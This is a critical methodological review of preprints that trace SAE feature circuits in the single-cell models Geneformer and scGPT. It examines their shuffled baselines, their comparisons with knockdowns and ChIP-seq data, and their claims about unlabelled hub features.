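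| Model, cells and SAE | Share a term | After shuffling | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562 cells, K562 SAE | 52.4% | 8.5% | 43.9 | 6.2 |
| Geneformer, K562 cells, mixed SAE | 68.5% | 23.4% | 45.1 | 2.9 |
| Geneformer, Tabula Sapiens cells, mixed SAE | 68.1% | 23.4% | 44.7 | 2.9 |
| scGPT, Tabula Sapiens cells | 50.9% | 12.3% | 38.6 | 4.1 |

The baseline confirms that connected features share terms more often than shuffled ones. But nearly all of the rise of 16 percentage points also appears in the shuffled data, which undermines the preprint's inference from that rise that SAEs trained on several tissues produce more coherent circuits.

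The shuffle is still too lenient for the selected features. It keeps the same term sets in each layer but reassigns them at random, so a feature with 140 terms will usually get a much shorter set. A stricter baseline would keep the terms of the feature that Kendiukhov switched off and replace each connected feature with a random one from the same layer that has about as many terms. The random draws of annotated features largely avoid this problem, but they are only a rough guide because they all come from the first layer and the comparison with them reuses the 8.5% from the full analysis.

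Even a genuine excess may arise simply because connected features share genes. Switching off a feature at CDK1's position changes the later activations at that position, so it will tend to affect other features that are active on CDK1. Both features then have CDK1 on their gene lists, which makes them more likely to match the same terms. To test whether the model connects processes rather than just genes, a researcher could count only connections between features that share no top genes.

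A missing baseline affects another result that the published version retains. Between 91% and 95% of the features that respond to an ablation also have a strong statistical association with features in the earlier layer, measured by PMI. Kendiukhov presents this as validation of both methods. But the PMI analysis links almost every feature:

| Layers | Features in the later layer with a PMI link | Ablation targets with a PMI link |
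|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 of 4,576 (89.6%) | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 of 4,598 (95.0%) | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 of 4,580 (91.8%) | 91.7% |

A random selection of features would overlap with the PMI results just as much, so the agreement validates neither method.

### Connections and real knockdowns

*Causal circuit tracing* also compares the connections with real knockdowns. If switching off one feature lowers another, Kendiukhov predicts that knocking down the first feature's top genes will lower the expression of the second's. The preprint reports that 56.4% of these predictions had the right direction and compares this with 50% for guessing. But most predictions and most observed changes are negative. If 85% of predictions and 55% of observations are negative and the two are unrelated, they still agree in

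$$0.85 \times 0.55 + 0.15 \times 0.45 = 53.5\%$$

of cases. The published version corrects for this. In K562 cells, 52.08% of predictions were right, against 52.06% expected from the proportions alone. In RPE1, a line of retinal cells, the figures were 56.40% and 56.05%.

Kendiukhov finds the results more encouraging for pairs where ChIP-seq, a method that locates where proteins bind to DNA, shows the factor binding near the target gene. In K562 cells, the excess for these pairs was 0.89 percentage points, about 30 times that of the other pairs. But with only 3,545 ChIP-seq-supported pairs, the excess is barely larger than its standard error, which is about 0.8 points even if all the pairs are independent. The ratio is large mainly because the excess for the other pairs is almost zero.

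The predicted pairs also appear in the ChIP-seq data 2.06 times as often as expected, compared with 1.12 times for TRRUST. The background is 184 factors and 22,076 genes, including many that K562 cells do not express. Factors tend to bind near active genes, and features can list only genes that the cells express, so part of this enrichment probably comes from the choice of background. Restricting the background to genes that Geneformer received would show how much enrichment remains.

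An argument against co-expression has a similar weakness. Kendiukhov found that correlation between the features' top genes explains less than 1% of the variation in connection strength. The analysis covers only pairs of features that passed the threshold for a connection, so it cannot show whether features with co-expressed top genes are more likely to be connected. It also summarises each pair by the largest of up to 225 gene correlations, a noisy measure that would hide a moderate relationship.

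### Hub features without labels

Kendiukhov later avoided selecting features by their labels by tracing all 4,065 sufficiently active features of layer 5, using 20 cells and three later layers. Eight of the 20 most connected features, called hubs, have no label, which *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* presents as a striking sign of annotation bias. It contrasts the 40% of hubs without a label with the 53.8% of all traced features that have one.

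That contrast compares a share of unlabelled features with a share of labelled ones. Of the traced features, 46.2% have no match, so a random sample of 20 would include about nine unmatched features, and more than a third of such samples would include eight or fewer. Hubs therefore don't lack labels unusually often. The two most connected features both have one, "negative regulation of gene expression" and "G2/M transition". The paper itself notes that labelled features are not significantly more or less common among the hubs.

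The number of connections is also an uncertain measure of importance. The study measures each effect by Cohen's $d$, calculated here as the average change divided by its standard deviation across cells. A change of −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005 gives a $d$ of −2 and counts as a strong connection, while a change of −1 with a standard deviation of 4 gives −0.25 and does not count. A hub may therefore have many tiny but consistent effects. Ranking features by how much their removal worsens the model's predictions would measure importance more directly.

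The same property of $d$ might explain why features of one pathway appeared redundant in the study. Switching off two such features together produced 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and switching off three produced 0.59 times the sum. If these ratios come from $d$ values, equal effects that vary independently would give $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ and $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$ even without redundancy, because the standard deviation also grows as effects add up.

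Unlabelled features are worth tracing whether or not hubs are unusual, because a study of annotated features alone misses all the others, however well connected they are. Selecting only the best-annotated features narrows the study further, towards housekeeping processes. This limited Kendiukhov's check of the K562 connections against a knockout experiment in human T cells. The experiment targeted 20 genes, mostly involved in restraining the immune response, and only one of them was among the top genes of the selected first-layer features. The predictions did no better than chance, but with so little overlap the test was unlikely to succeed.
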